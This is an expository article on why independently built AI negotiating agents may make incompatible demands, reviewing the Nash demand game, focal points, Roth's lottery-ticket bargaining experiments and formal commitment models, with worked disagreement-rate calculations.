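# Measuring the risk of incompatible demands between firm AI negotiators

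## Incompatible demands and how to count them

Bargaining is how parties decide to share a gain that none of them can get alone. It can fail even when every party would prefer a deal to no deal, because the shares they insist on can add up to more than the gain. Suppose two companies pool their orders, and a supplier offers them a discount worth 100 if they first agree how to split it. Each company sends a purchasing agent, either a person or software. The first agent insists on 60 because its company accounts for 60 percent of the order. The second insists on 50, arguing that neither company can get the discount without the other. The demands total 110, neither agent moves, and both companies get nothing, although any split that gave each something would have left both better off.

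Economists have studied this kind of failure since the 1950s, mostly with human subjects. It arises for AI because of how companies are likely to build and deploy negotiating software. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them and deploy it without consulting the other. Each system would then have its own rule for dividing gains, and nobody would have checked that the two rules are compatible. How often such a pair fails should depend on what each side demands, how firmly it holds to that demand, and how uncertain it is about the other side.

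### The Nash demand game

The standard model of the problem comes from John Nash. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) proposed treating negotiation as a non-cooperative game, in which each player chooses its move separately. In what economists now call the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand shares of a divisible good. If the demands total no more than the amount available, each player gets what it demanded, and nobody gets any remainder. If they total more, the demands are incompatible, and each player gets its disagreement payoff, which is what it has without a deal. Researchers now have language models play this game. In the version in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), the players divide 100 tokens, and both get zero if their demands total more than 100.

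Rationality alone does not settle what to ask for. Suppose two players demand 60 and 40 out of 100, and each gets zero if they disagree. If the first player raises its demand to 61, the demands clash and it loses the 60 it would have had. If it drops to 59, it gets 1 less. The second player faces the same choice at 40. Neither can gain by changing its demand alone, which makes the pair of demands a Nash equilibrium. The same is true of 50–50, 73–27 and, as Crawford (2013) notes in *Behavioural Economics*, every exact division that leaves both players at least as well off as disagreement. A player who knew the other's demand would ask for the rest, but each would need to know the other's demand first.

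*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) explains that some equilibria waste the gain. If both players demand all 100, neither can do better by asking for less, so complete failure is an equilibrium. Players may also randomize, for example by asking for 60 with probability *p* and for 40 otherwise. A demand of 40 always fits, so it earns 40. A demand of 60 fits only when the other player asks for 40, so it earns 60 × (1 − *p*) on average. A player will mix the two demands only if they earn the same, which requires *p* = 1/3. Both players then ask for 60 in one encounter out of nine, so the disagreement rate, the fraction of encounters that end with no deal, is about 11 percent. With demands of 75 and 25, the same calculation gives *p* = 2/3 and a disagreement rate of about 44 percent, even though both players are rational and want a deal.

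Theorists have added assumptions that pick out a single division. These usually give each player its disagreement payoff plus half of what remains, so with disagreement payoffs *d*₁ and *d*₂ the first player gets ½(100 + *d*₁ − *d*₂). If the first company could save 20 by ordering alone and the second could save nothing, the formula gives 60–40. This solves the problem only if both players adopt the formula, and people mostly do not. Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects adjusted their demands to the disagreement payoffs only about 27 percent as much as the formula implies when neither player's payoff exceeded half the total.

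### What makes one division stand out

In practice people often coordinate anyway. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) asked an informal sample of people to play the demand game with $100, and 36 out of 40 claimed $50. Schelling's explanation is that an even split is a focal point, an outcome that stands out, so each side expects the other to expect it. On this account, people can coordinate on the even split because it is conspicuous, even if it is not especially fair.

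A second problem of Schelling's shows how easily a focal point can move. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax, and each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares fall short of $25, each pays the full amount. Mathematically, this is the same as dividing $25, yet 5 of the 6 respondents in the high-income role and 7 of the 10 in the low-income role chose a 15–10 division, in proportion to income. When Schelling added details of family size and spending habits, most respondents went back to equal shares. The samples are tiny, and Schelling calls them unscientific. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, report that later experiments widely replicated the basic effect, but the firmest results concern games without conflicts of interest between the players.

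The first purchasing agent insists on a 60–40 split, the same ratio as the proportional tax split of 15–10. The second insists on an equal split. Either division might have been the obvious choice without the other as an alternative.

Both agents are following a fairness norm, a rule for choosing among the splits that both sides prefer to no deal. Examples include dividing equally and picking the outcome with the largest total. Machine-learning researchers often write these rules as welfare functions, formulas that score an outcome for the two sides together. A fairness norm can create a focal point, but it doesn't always. A developer might build an agent to divide in proportion to contributions because the developer thinks that is fair, with no reason to expect the other side's agent to do the same. The norm then determines what the agent demands but doesn't help it coordinate.

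### Large demands and stubborn ones

A "firm" negotiator can be one that makes a large demand or one that is rigid. Rigidity is a separate property from the size of the demand, and is the probability that a negotiator keeps its demand after learning that it clashes with the other side's.

Whether an agent with a large demand is more likely to cause a failure than one with a rigid demand depends on the partner and on whether the agents can revise their demands. For example, one agent might open at 80 but accept whatever the other side leaves if it meets resistance, while another opens at 50 and never moves. If the partner asks for 50 and the agents have only one chance, only the second agent gets a deal. If the partner holds out for 55 and the rules allow revision, the first agent settles for 45 and the second gets nothing.

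An agent's rigidity can also depend on its current demand. Schelling argued that a bargainer who retreats from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there, whereas one who retreats to 49 seems likely to keep conceding. An agent might therefore give up 60 readily but never go below 50. It might also attach a penalty to its own retreat or make retreat impossible. This is called commitment, and it has its own body of formal theory.

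Revising a demand does not always mean conceding, either, since some agents respond to a clash by widening it. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) covers 1,080 trials in which LLM-based driving agents bargained over several rounds, and 330 of them ended without agreement. After one agent applied pressure, the other more often lowered its bid in the trials that ended in agreement and more often raised it in those that broke down. This comparison groups trials by how they ended, so it cannot establish that the response to pressure decided the result.

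### Clashes, disagreements and lost value

A study can measure at least three things: the share of encounters in which the demands are incompatible, the share that end without a deal, and the value that the two sides could have gained but did not. In the Nash demand game, the first two are identical by rule. They can differ if agents may revise their demands, since a pair can start with incompatible demands and settle later.

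A simple model connects them. Let *c* be the share of encounters that begin with a clash, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rigidities of the two agents. If the agents decide independently whether to hold, and if it takes only one of them giving way to close the gap, then

disagreement rate = *c* × *r*₁ × *r*₂.

With clashes in 40 percent of encounters and a rigidity of 0.7 on each side, about 20 percent of encounters end with no deal. In real negotiations, however, a concession can be too small to secure a deal, and each agent's decision to hold may depend on what it sees the other do.

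Even when there is no revision, the disagreement rate does not capture all the lost value. The players who randomize between 60 and 40 clash in one encounter out of nine, which loses them an average of 11 out of every 100. In four encounters out of nine, both ask for 40, so they reach a deal but leave 20 unclaimed, which adds an average loss of 9. Disagreement therefore accounts for only a little more than half of the total average loss of 20.

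Anbarci and Feltovich directly compare bargaining with and without revision. Students at the University of Aberdeen bargained over £10, having first earned their disagreement payoffs at a rate of 15 pence for each string of letters they encoded. Some played the Nash demand game, while others had about two minutes to exchange proposals and could accept any proposal from the other side. The disagreement rate was 38.2 percent in the demand game and 20.0 percent with revision. Agreements in the demand game also left about 5 percent of the money unclaimed on average, compared with almost none with revision. If the pairs that failed to agree had typical disagreement payoffs, subjects lost nearly half of the possible gain from a deal in the demand game and about a fifth with revision.

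The ratio of 20.0 to 38.2 is not a sound measure of rigidity. People who know they can lower their demands later may well open higher, so the initial clash rate with revision was probably not 38.2 percent.

It is also harder to say what someone's demand is when they make several proposals. Crawford defines it as the lowest share a bargainer can be induced to accept by the deadline. This is the right quantity in theory, but it can't be observed when talks fail. For failed negotiations, Anbarci and Feltovich used the lowest amount each bargainer had proposed for itself. A subject who never proposed less than £5.50 might still have taken £5, so this measure can make the final positions look further apart than they were. Running out of time is a less likely explanation for most of the failures, because 66.4 percent of the subjects who failed to agree had made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

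All of this assumes that some deal was worth making. In the Aberdeen experiment, the two disagreement payoffs always added up to less than the £10 to be split, so every failure to agree wasted money. Where no available split beats walking away for both sides, failing to agree is warranted and should be counted separately.

### Why the rate belongs to a pair

Consider three agents that always make the same demand out of 100 and never revise it. The table gives the result for each pairing.

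| | Partner asks for 60 | Partner asks for 50 | Partner asks for 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks for 60** | No deal, 100 lost | No deal, 100 lost | Deal, nothing lost |
| **Agent asks for 50** | No deal, 100 lost | Deal, nothing lost | Deal, 10 lost |
| **Agent asks for 40** | Deal, nothing lost | Deal, 10 lost | Deal, 20 lost |

The agent that asks for 60 has a disagreement rate of either 100 percent or zero, depending on the partner, so it has no single rate of its own. But its solo demand distribution, which is how often it makes each possible demand, can be measured without reference to a particular partner. When demands are simultaneous and final, two such distributions are enough to calculate the disagreement rate. The probability of each pair of demands is the product of their individual probabilities, and the disagreement rate is the sum over all pairs that exceed the total.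 Of Schelling's 40 respondents, for example, 36 claimed $50, one claimed $49 and one claimed $49.99. Even if the other two had claimed far more than half, at most 77 of the 780 possible pairs would have clashed, or about 10 percent.

The calculation needs a separate distribution for each role, because pooling the roles can give the wrong match rate. Isoni and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which two players chose between two splits and got paid only if they chose the same one. Each split gave one player $5.10 and the other $5, and one of the splits carried a label that stood out. Across both roles, 52 percent of players chose the labelled split. If both roles had chosen it at that rate, randomly drawn pairs would have matched about half the time. The expected match rate was 38 percent, because players favoured by the labelled split were less likely than their partners to choose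 it.

The same issue arises in choosing which AI systems to test together. Self-play pairs an agent with a copy of itself or with the partner it was trained with. Cross-play pairs agents that were built or trained separately. The table shows self-play on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The agent that asks for 50 does perfectly there, so a developer who tested only self-play would not learn that it fails against an agent that asks for 60.

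Cross-play is not always worse, however. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic tests for language models, scores pairs by how often their joint choice yields the largest total payoff. The average was 0.63 in self-play and 0.57 in cross-play. But in the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, cross-play was 6 points better, because two copies of one model tended to each insist on the outcome they preferred. *GT-HarmBench* reconstructs its cross-play scores from the self-play runs, which is legitimate because each model chose without any information about its opponent. Agents that can talk or revise their demands have to be run against each other, because each agent's later demands depend on what its partner has done. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate realistic scenarios, reports results for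 same-model and mixed pairings separately.

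## Human bargainers with two competing ideas of a fair split

From the late 1970s, the economist Alvin Roth and several colleagues ran experiments with people in a position much like that of the two purchasing agents. Two people had to divide something, and each could point to a different division as the equal one. The experimenters also controlled what each person knew, so the results show how the disagreement rate depends on what people know about each other as well as on what they demand.

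### Equal tickets or equal money

The subjects divided 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a cash prize, but the two players often had different prizes. Suppose one can win $20 and the other $5. If they take 50 tickets each, they have the same chance of winning, but the $20 player can expect $10 on average and the $5 player only $2.50. If the $20 player takes 20 tickets and the $5 player takes 80, their expected winnings are equal, at $4 each. The players sat at separate terminals, exchanged written messages and proposals, and got nothing if they had not agreed by a deadline.

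Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, explains why the players bargained over lottery tickets instead of money. Theories such as Nash's predict the outcome of bargaining from the players' utilities, numbers that represent a person's preferences, including their attitude to risk. Experimenters cannot observe utilities directly. But in the lottery game a player either wins the prize or wins nothing, and because the scale of utility is arbitrary, the theorist can set the prize at 1 and nothing at 0. Holding 70 of the 100 tickets gives a 70% chance of winning and so has a utility of 0.7, whether the prize is $5 or $20 and whether or not the player likes risk.

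Knowing the prizes should therefore not matter. The theory uses only the number of tickets each player would get from any deal, and both players know this. Their positions are identical, so the theory predicts a 50–50 split of the tickets regardless of the prizes. The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* add that this prediction assumes each player cares only about their own winnings.

The prediction failed in the first experiment, from 1979, whose results appear in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982). One player could win $1.25 and the other $3.75, so an equal-money split gave the player with the smaller prize 75 tickets, 50 more than the other player. In the eight pairs who knew only their own prizes, the player with the smaller prize got 2.5 fewer tickets than the other player on average. In the 11 pairs who knew both prizes, that player got 34.6 more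 on average. Roth reports that agreements in such games tended to gather around the two equal splits, so this average does not mean that most pairs settled between them.

In 1981, Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan tested whether knowing the prizes mattered only because it gave the players more to argue about. They stated the prizes in chips, which each player could exchange for money at a private rate. Players who knew each other's chip prizes but not the exchange rates could make the same arguments about chips that others had made about money. Roth and Schoumaker recount in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982) that the experimenters expected these arguments to work, but agreements stayed close to 50–50. Apparently, an argument for a larger share worked only if the other side took it seriously.

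Crawford (1997), in *Theory and experiment in the analysis of strategic interaction*, suggests that subjects ranked kinds of equality by relevance, with money first, then tickets, then chips, and used the highest-ranked one their shared knowledge allowed. This describes the chip results well. But if everyone had shared the ranking, pairs who knew both money prizes would have settled on equal money every time, and many did not.

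Bargainers with two possible norms do not always disagree. Roth and Malouf describe a 1975 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which ten pairs divided 60 chips, worth 1 cent each to one player and 2 cents each to the other. All ten pairs equalized the money by giving 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second. Roth and Malouf thought their own results might have varied so much more because Roth's subjects were anonymous, whereas these pairs sat together at a table.

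### Who knows about the second norm

The 1979 experiment could not separate the effect of one player's knowledge from the effect of the other's. Roth and Murnighan separated them in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (1982), using prizes of $20 and $5. Every player knew their own prize, and the experimenters varied which players knew both.

They also varied whether this was common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. In half the conditions, both players read the same instructions saying who would learn what. In the other half, they were told only that the other player might or might not know their prize. The disagreement rates below come from *Nash Bargaining*, and the description of the agreements comes from Roth.

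| Who knows both prizes | Where agreements cluster | No deal, with common knowledge | No deal, without common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither player** | 50–50 | 14% | 8% |
| **Only the $20 player** | 50–50 | 20% | 17% |
| **Only the $5 player** | 50–50 and 20–80 | 19% | 33% |
| **Both players** | 50–50 and 20–80 | 17% | 26% |

The 20–80 split became a focal point only when the $5 player knew both prizes. A $20 player who knew both could have proposed it, but according to Crawford these players usually refused to reveal their own prize. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, yet most settled for 50–50. This suggests that the $20 players used their information strategically, and that the $5 players accepted the only norm both sides could apply rather than risk getting nothing. The behavior is harder to explain if the players were simply trying to be fair.

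A second norm raised the disagreement rate mainly when the players were also unsure what the other side knew. Without common knowledge, the rate averaged 12.5 percent in the two conditions where the $5 player did not know both prizes and 29.5 percent in the two where that player did. With common knowledge, the corresponding averages were 17 and 18 percent.

The condition with the highest rate, 33 percent, shows how this can happen. The $5 player knows that the prizes are unequal and asks for more tickets. The $20 player does not know this and may honestly doubt it. But the $5 player cannot tell whether the doubt is a bargaining tactic, and so has reason to keep insisting. The rate was 19 percent with common knowledge, where the $5 player knows that the other side has not seen the smaller prize.

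Roth reports that, without common knowledge, informed $5 players got better terms but disagreed more often, and the two effects just offset each other, so insisting was not necessarily a mistake. For example, a player who gets 50 tickets in 92 percent of encounters and nothing in the rest averages 46. If disagreements rise to 33 percent, the player needs about 69 tickets per agreement to keep that average. Roth takes the result as evidence that $5 players did not, as a group, persist in unrealistic ambitions. The two players in a pair still lost more between them, because every additional disagreement wasted all 100 tickets.

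### Roth's focal point model

In 1985, Roth proposed a model in which bargainers disagree because they fail to coordinate on one of two focal points. Crawford describes it as a Nash demand game in which each player considers only two demands. The $20 player asks for 50 tickets or accepts 20. The $5 player asks for 80 or accepts 50. If each holds out for the split they prefer, the demands total 130 tickets and there is no deal. If only one gives way, they agree on the other's preferred split.

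As in the earlier 60–40 example, the players randomize, and each player's two demands must yield the same number of tickets on average. If the $5 player holds out with probability *q*, the $20 player gets 20 tickets by giving way and 50 × (1 − *q*) by holding out, so *q* = 0.6. If the $20 player holds out with probability *p*, the $5 player gets 50 tickets by giving way and 80 × (1 − *p*) by holding out, so *p* = 0.375. Both hold out, and therefore disagree, in 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5 percent of encounters.

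The same steps work for other prizes. If *h* is the number of tickets that the equal-money split gives to the player with the smaller prize, then

disagreement rate = (*h* − 50)² / (50 × *h*).

The rate rises as the two splits move further apart. A player then loses more by conceding, so will concede only if holding out carries a greater risk of ending with nothing.

This calculation also depends on what happens if both players give way, asking for 20 and 50 tickets and leaving 30 unclaimed. In the usual demand game nobody gets the remainder, but Connell and Rasmusen point out in *Splitting a Pie* that Nash used a version in which the players share it equally. Sharing makes giving way more attractive, since a player who gives way may also get a share of the remainder, and it lowers the predicted disagreement rate.

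| Ratio of prizes | Equal-money split | Predicted rate, remainder lost | Predicted rate, remainder shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3 to 2** | 40–60 | 3% | 1% |
| **3 to 1** | 25–75 | 17% | 7% |
| **4 to 1** | 20–80 | 23% | 10% |
| **9 to 1** | 10–90 | 36% | 19% |

For the 1982 prizes, the model with a lost remainder predicts a rate of 22.5 percent, close to the observed average of about 24 percent across the four conditions with two focal points. But people who can exchange proposals until a deadline are unlikely to leave 30 tickets unclaimed. When Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects could revise their demands, they left almost nothing unclaimed. The version with a shared remainder is more realistic for this kind of bargaining, but it predicts 10 percent, well below the observed rates.

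Neither version explains why pairs with only one focal point also failed to agree about 15 percent of the time. Assuming that 15 percent fail for unrelated reasons and that the second norm adds 10 points would bring the total close to 24 percent, but it would not explain why the second norm added only about one point with common knowledge. Nothing in the model would make common knowledge matter.

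Crawford judges the model more favourably. He finds its predictions close to the disagreement rates across Roth's early experiments, but adds that a more comprehensive 1988 experiment by Roth, Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker showed that the model does not fully explain how the rate varies. The model plausibly explains why distance between norms should matter, but its exact percentages are too unreliable to use as forecasts for a new setting.

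Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, a demand game in which two players had to pool four aces to earn £10. If one player held three aces and the other held one, they could split the money equally or in proportion to their aces, at £7.50 and £2.50. Among players with one ace, 48 percent demanded £5 and 33 percent demanded £2.50. Among players with three, 52 percent demanded £5, 24 percent demanded £6 and only 12 percent demanded £7.50.

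These solo demand distributions give an estimate of how often random pairs would clash. A demand of £5 from the player with one ace is incompatible with £6 or £7.50 from the other, and about 17 percent of pairs would clash in this way alone. When each player held two aces, both norms pointed to £5 and 95 percent of players demanded it, so at most about 10 percent of those pairs could have clashed. The second norm therefore raised the expected disagreement rate, even though few of the players it favoured demanded the full amount it implied.

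A wider gap between bargainers can also matter because it takes longer to close. In *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, a shorter deadline made disagreements more frequent, especially for pairs whose first proposals conflicted more. First proposals and concessions were very similar across levels of time pressure. Bargainers with less time may therefore fail to close a gap that they could have closed with more.

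### Self-serving judgements of fairness

In Roth's model, players know both norms and choose which one to insist on. Each side may instead sincerely believe that the norm favouring it is the fair one. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Their subjects played plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Each subject privately stated what would be fair, and then the pair tried to negotiate a settlement. The further apart the two judgements were, the more likely the pair was to reach an impasse.

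This correlation does not show that the judgements caused the impasse, since a stubborn person might both give an extreme answer and refuse to concede. The experimenters therefore told some subjects their roles before they read the case materials and others only afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and negotiated under the same rules. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others.

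The focal point model cannot easily explain this difference. Both groups read the same materials, so any settlement that stood out to one group should have stood out to the other. A self-serving reading of the evidence is a better explanation. There is less scope for this bias in the lottery game, which has two simple numerical splits, than in a lawsuit, where the two sides can weigh many facts differently. But bias could still affect which kind of equality a player considers relevant.

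Self-serving bias does not easily explain Roth and Murnighan's results. When only the $5 player knew both prizes, the disagreement rate was 33 percent if this was not common knowledge and 19 percent if it was. Each player had the same prize and the same information about the other's prize in both cases, so any bias in judging what split those prizes justified should have been about the same. The cases differed in what the players knew about each other's knowledge, which matters if they are trying to predict how the other will respond.

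The two explanations are compatible. When several norms are available, self-serving bias may lead each side to choose the one that favours it, and expectations about the other side may then determine whether each side holds to its choice. Having people assess the case before they know their side should help reduce disagreement if the problem is biased judgement, and making sure that each side knows what the other knows should help if the problem is coordination. The experiments give some support to each remedy, but in different kinds of bargaining.

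### Bargaining power

The unequal agreements in the lottery games do not fit the simpler explanation that one side had more power. Each player could veto any deal, and both got nothing without one. The player with the smaller prize had no better alternative to use as a threat, but often got more than half of the tickets.

Roth and Schoumaker held the players' power constant in a different way, by changing only their experience. One player could win $40 and the other $10. If their initial demands clashed, a second step measured rigidity directly by letting each player either repeat the demand or accept what the other's demand left. If both repeated, they got nothing.

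For the first 15 games, the subjects unknowingly played against a computer. The programs led one group towards 20–80, the equal-money split, and another towards 50–50. Both groups then played ten games against others in their own group, and could see how each opponent had behaved in the last five games against the program. Groups with different expectations obtained different payoffs, although the rules and prizes were the same. Expectations can therefore sustain more than one division of the same gain, as the focal point explanation requires.

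Power still affects what people do once their demands clash. Bolton and Karagözoğlu (2016), in *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game*, had 86 pairs of students play department heads dividing a salary budget. The past division was 75–25 in favour of the better performer, so one side could appeal to precedent and the other to equality. In some pairs, the better performer could make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer.

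Before bargaining, the subjects also answered a question adapted from Babcock and colleagues about what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The competing norms mainly influenced these judgements and the opening offers. The power to make a final offer mainly influenced concessions, with subjects more likely to concede when the other person had that power. Most settlements still fell between 50–50 and 75–25.

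### When an equal split is worse than no deal

Bargainers find a difference in power harder to ignore when it makes one of the norms unacceptable to one of them. Suppose two people are dividing £10, and without a deal one gets £6 and the other £1. An equal split would leave the first person £1 worse off than walking away. A deal could still make both better off, because their disagreement payoffs total only £7. Sharing the remaining £3 equally would give them £7.50 and £2.50. But if the second person insists on £5, any demand that gives the first more than £6 would bring the total above £10.

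In about a quarter of the encounters in Anbarci and Feltovich's experiment, one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the £10, so an equal split was worse for that player than no deal. In these encounters, subjects adjusted their demands more to their disagreement payoffs, and the formula that shares the gain equally worked better than it did in the others. If subjects had been responding only to power, it should have worked about as well in both. The difference suggests that the 50–50 norm limited the adjustment in the other encounters, although Anbarci and Feltovich leave open whether people follow that norm because it is focal or because they prefer equality.

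Removing the norm did not fully solve the problem in the Nash demand game, where subjects still responded much less than the formula predicts. Only those who could exchange proposals responded about as much as predicted. A likely reason is that two people who can no longer use an equal split must find another division, which is harder when each has to guess the other's demand.

The equal-split norm sometimes persists. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which many pairs split the money equally even though one person would have earned considerably more without a deal. Those subjects bargained face to face and signed a joint record of their agreement, so they may have been reluctant to look greedy.

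Crawford summarizes an experiment by Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) that measured disagreement rates in a related problem. Two players divided a sum that could be large or small, but only one of them knew which it was. The other could reasonably ask for half of the large sum. When the sum was small, 5 to 17 percent of encounters ended without a deal in the treatments where the informed player could afford to concede that much, and 12 to 39 percent did in the treatments where the informed player could not. A person who asks for half of the large sum may have no way of knowing that the other side can't give that much.

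## How firmness and uncertainty produce impasse in formal models

Being unable to give way can be an advantage. If one side cannot accept less than 70 out of 100 and the other knows it, the other must choose between 30 and nothing. Bargainers therefore have a reason to limit their own freedom, and an impasse follows if both do it. Formal models specify when two rational people would take that risk. They also show how bargaining can fail when neither side has limited its freedom, because neither can predict the other's demand.

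### Binding oneself to a demand

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, since the seller knows the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not sell, has to accept that price.

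A buyer's commitment to a maximum price fails if the seller has already committed to a higher minimum. Schelling imagines a buyer and seller who bargain by letter in a culture where a certain oath makes an offer final. The oath binds each writer on signing, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If the letters cross, the buyer may be unable to pay more than $16,000 and the seller unable to take less than $19,000. They then cannot make a sale, although each oath would have worked against someone who had not yet signed.

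Few real commitments are as strong as the oath. A bargainer can send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, as a company might with negotiating software, or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. Union leaders can stir up their members until the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. Schelling notes that neither side may know how strong such a commitment is. Even the bet can be undone, because the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing.

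Two sides that fear a stalemate may also agree to negotiate in secret, because neither can stake its reputation on a concession that the public will never see.

### A simple model of attempted commitment

The following model is a simplified illustration and does not come from any of the papers discussed here. Two agents divide one unit of value. Each decides, without seeing the other's choice, whether to try to commit to a share *d* of more than one half. An attempt succeeds with probability *q*, independently of whether the other agent's attempt succeeds. An agent that has not committed accepts whatever a committed partner leaves. If neither has committed, they split the unit equally. Each agent's payoff is as follows.

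| | Partner has committed | Partner has not committed |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has committed** | 0 | *d* |
| **Agent has not committed** | 1 − *d* | ½ |

Let *m* be the probability that the partner ends up committed. Compared with staying flexible, a commitment gains *d* − ½ if the partner is flexible and loses 1 − *d* if the partner has committed. An attempt is therefore worth making if

(1 − *m*)(*d* − ½) > *m*(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *m* < 2*d* − 1.

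With *d* = 0.7, an agent should try to commit as long as the chance that its partner has committed is below 40 percent.

If *q* is less than 2*d* − 1, this condition holds even against a partner that always tries. Both agents then always try, and both succeed with probability *q*². If *q* is greater than 2*d* − 1, two agents that always tried would each regret it. In the symmetric equilibrium, where both follow the same strategy, each tries just often enough to make *m* equal to 2*d* − 1. Both end up committed with probability (2*d* − 1)². In general,

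disagreement rate = (the smaller of *q* and 2*d* − 1)².

| Share claimed | Chance that an attempt sticks | How often each agent tries | Disagreement rate | Average share per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **70 out of 100** | 30% | Always | 9% | 45.5 |
| **70 out of 100** | 80% | Half the time | 16% | 42 |
| **90 out of 100** | 80% | Always | 64% | 18 |

In every case, both agents would do better if neither could commit, because each would get 50. When attempts to commit to claiming 70 succeed only 30 percent of the time, each agent gains by trying regardless of what the other does, so the agents face a prisoner's dilemma.

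Making commitments more reliable raises the disagreement rate only up to a point. At a share of 70, that point is *q* = 0.4. Beyond it, agents try to commit less often, and the rate stays at 16 percent. Raising the share from 70 to 90 makes agents more willing to risk a clash, because giving way yields 10 instead of 30.

These numbers also fit the earlier formula, in which the disagreement rate is the fraction of encounters that begin with a clash multiplied by the two agents' rigidities. At a share of 70 and *q* = 0.8, both agents try to commit in 25 percent of encounters, and each has a rigidity of 0.8, which gives a disagreement rate of 16 percent. But the clash rate here depends on rigidity. If rigidity rose to 0.9, agents would try to commit less often, so a prediction that kept the clash rate at 25 percent would be too high, at about 20 percent.

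When *q* is greater than 2*d* − 1, there are also two asymmetric equilibria with no impasse. Suppose the share is 70, *q* is 0.8, and one agent always tries to commit. Its partner faces an 80 percent chance of meeting a commitment, which is above the 40 percent limit, so it does better by never trying. The first agent then has no reason to stop. The first agent averages 66 and the second 34, so each would prefer to be the one that tries to commit, and two agents that have never met may have no way to settle which of them it will be. With *q* at 0.3, these equilibria do not exist, so agents that maximize their own shares cannot coordinate on one to avoid the 9 percent disagreement rate.

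### Letting bargainers choose their demands

The illustration takes the share and the chance of success as given. Crawford's 1982 model, the first formal treatment of Schelling's argument, lets the bargainers choose their demands and explains why they might keep a commitment. As Dutta (2011) describes the model in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, two bargainers state their demands simultaneously. If the demands clash, each chooses whether to stand firm or accept the other's offer, and backing down has a cost. When stating their demands, the bargainers know only how likely different costs are. Each then learns its own cost but not the other's.

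Crawford found this model too hard to solve with a continuous range of costs, so he concentrated on costs that are either zero or too high for anyone to back down. The probability of the high cost then plays the role of *q*. If this probability is low enough, every equilibrium includes some disagreement. If it is high, equilibria without disagreement typically exist, although Gori and Villanacci later showed that disagreement can be an equilibrium in that case too.

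In Dutta's version of the model, bargainers who both back down split the difference between their demands, and disagreement is unavoidable whenever *q* is below one half. Suppose *q* is 0.3 and both sides plan to ask for 50, but one side considers asking for 70 instead. In 21 percent of encounters, only this side has the high cost, and it gets 70. In another 21 percent, only the other side has the high cost, and this side accepts 50. In 49 percent, both back down and this side gets 60. In the remaining 9 percent, neither can back down and both get nothing. Asking for 70 therefore yields 54.6 on average, more than the 50 this side would get under the original plan. Whatever other division the two might plan, there is a similar incentive to ask for more.

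Raising a demand further does not always help, because a bargainer who could back down will refuse to if the offer is too small. In one equilibrium of Dutta's version, each side demands (1 + *q*)/2, which is just low enough for a partner with no cost of backing down to accept. When *q* is 0.3, both demand 65 and disagree in 9 percent of encounters, and when *q* is 0.8, both demand 90 and disagree in 64 percent. In the second case, either side could guarantee itself a deal by asking for the 10 that the other leaves, but demanding 90 yields 18 on average.

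Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008), in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, obtain a stronger result by assuming that an attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability, however large the demand. The small cost rules out modest commitments. If one side expects the other to commit to 60 out of 100, it does better to wait and accept the remaining 40 than to bear the cost of committing to the same share. But if one side is going to wait, the other should commit to the whole 100.

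To find out what rational bargainers would do, Ellingsen and Miettinen repeatedly discard any strategy that does worse than some alternative against everything the other side might still do. If commitments always succeed, three outcomes remain: one side gets everything, the other side does, or conflict is highly likely. If commitments sometimes fail, only one outcome remains. Both sides try to claim everything, and conflict follows with probability *q*², where *q* is the probability that a commitment succeeds.

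Less reliable commitments make conflict harder to avoid. A bargainer facing a claim to the whole 100 that is certain to hold gains nothing by making a rival claim, and so may as well wait. If the other side's claim fails 5 percent of the time, a rival claim has some chance of winning everything and is worth attempting if it costs little enough. The same is true for the other side, so with *q* at 0.95, both try and about 90 percent of encounters end in conflict.

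This conclusion depends on when and how people can commit. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* limits it to cases in which people can attempt commitments only before negotiations begin. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) add in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* that outcomes are efficient in models where both sides know the penalty for backing down and choose whether to back down. In those models, commitment typically affects only who gets more.

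### Whether the larger demand gives way

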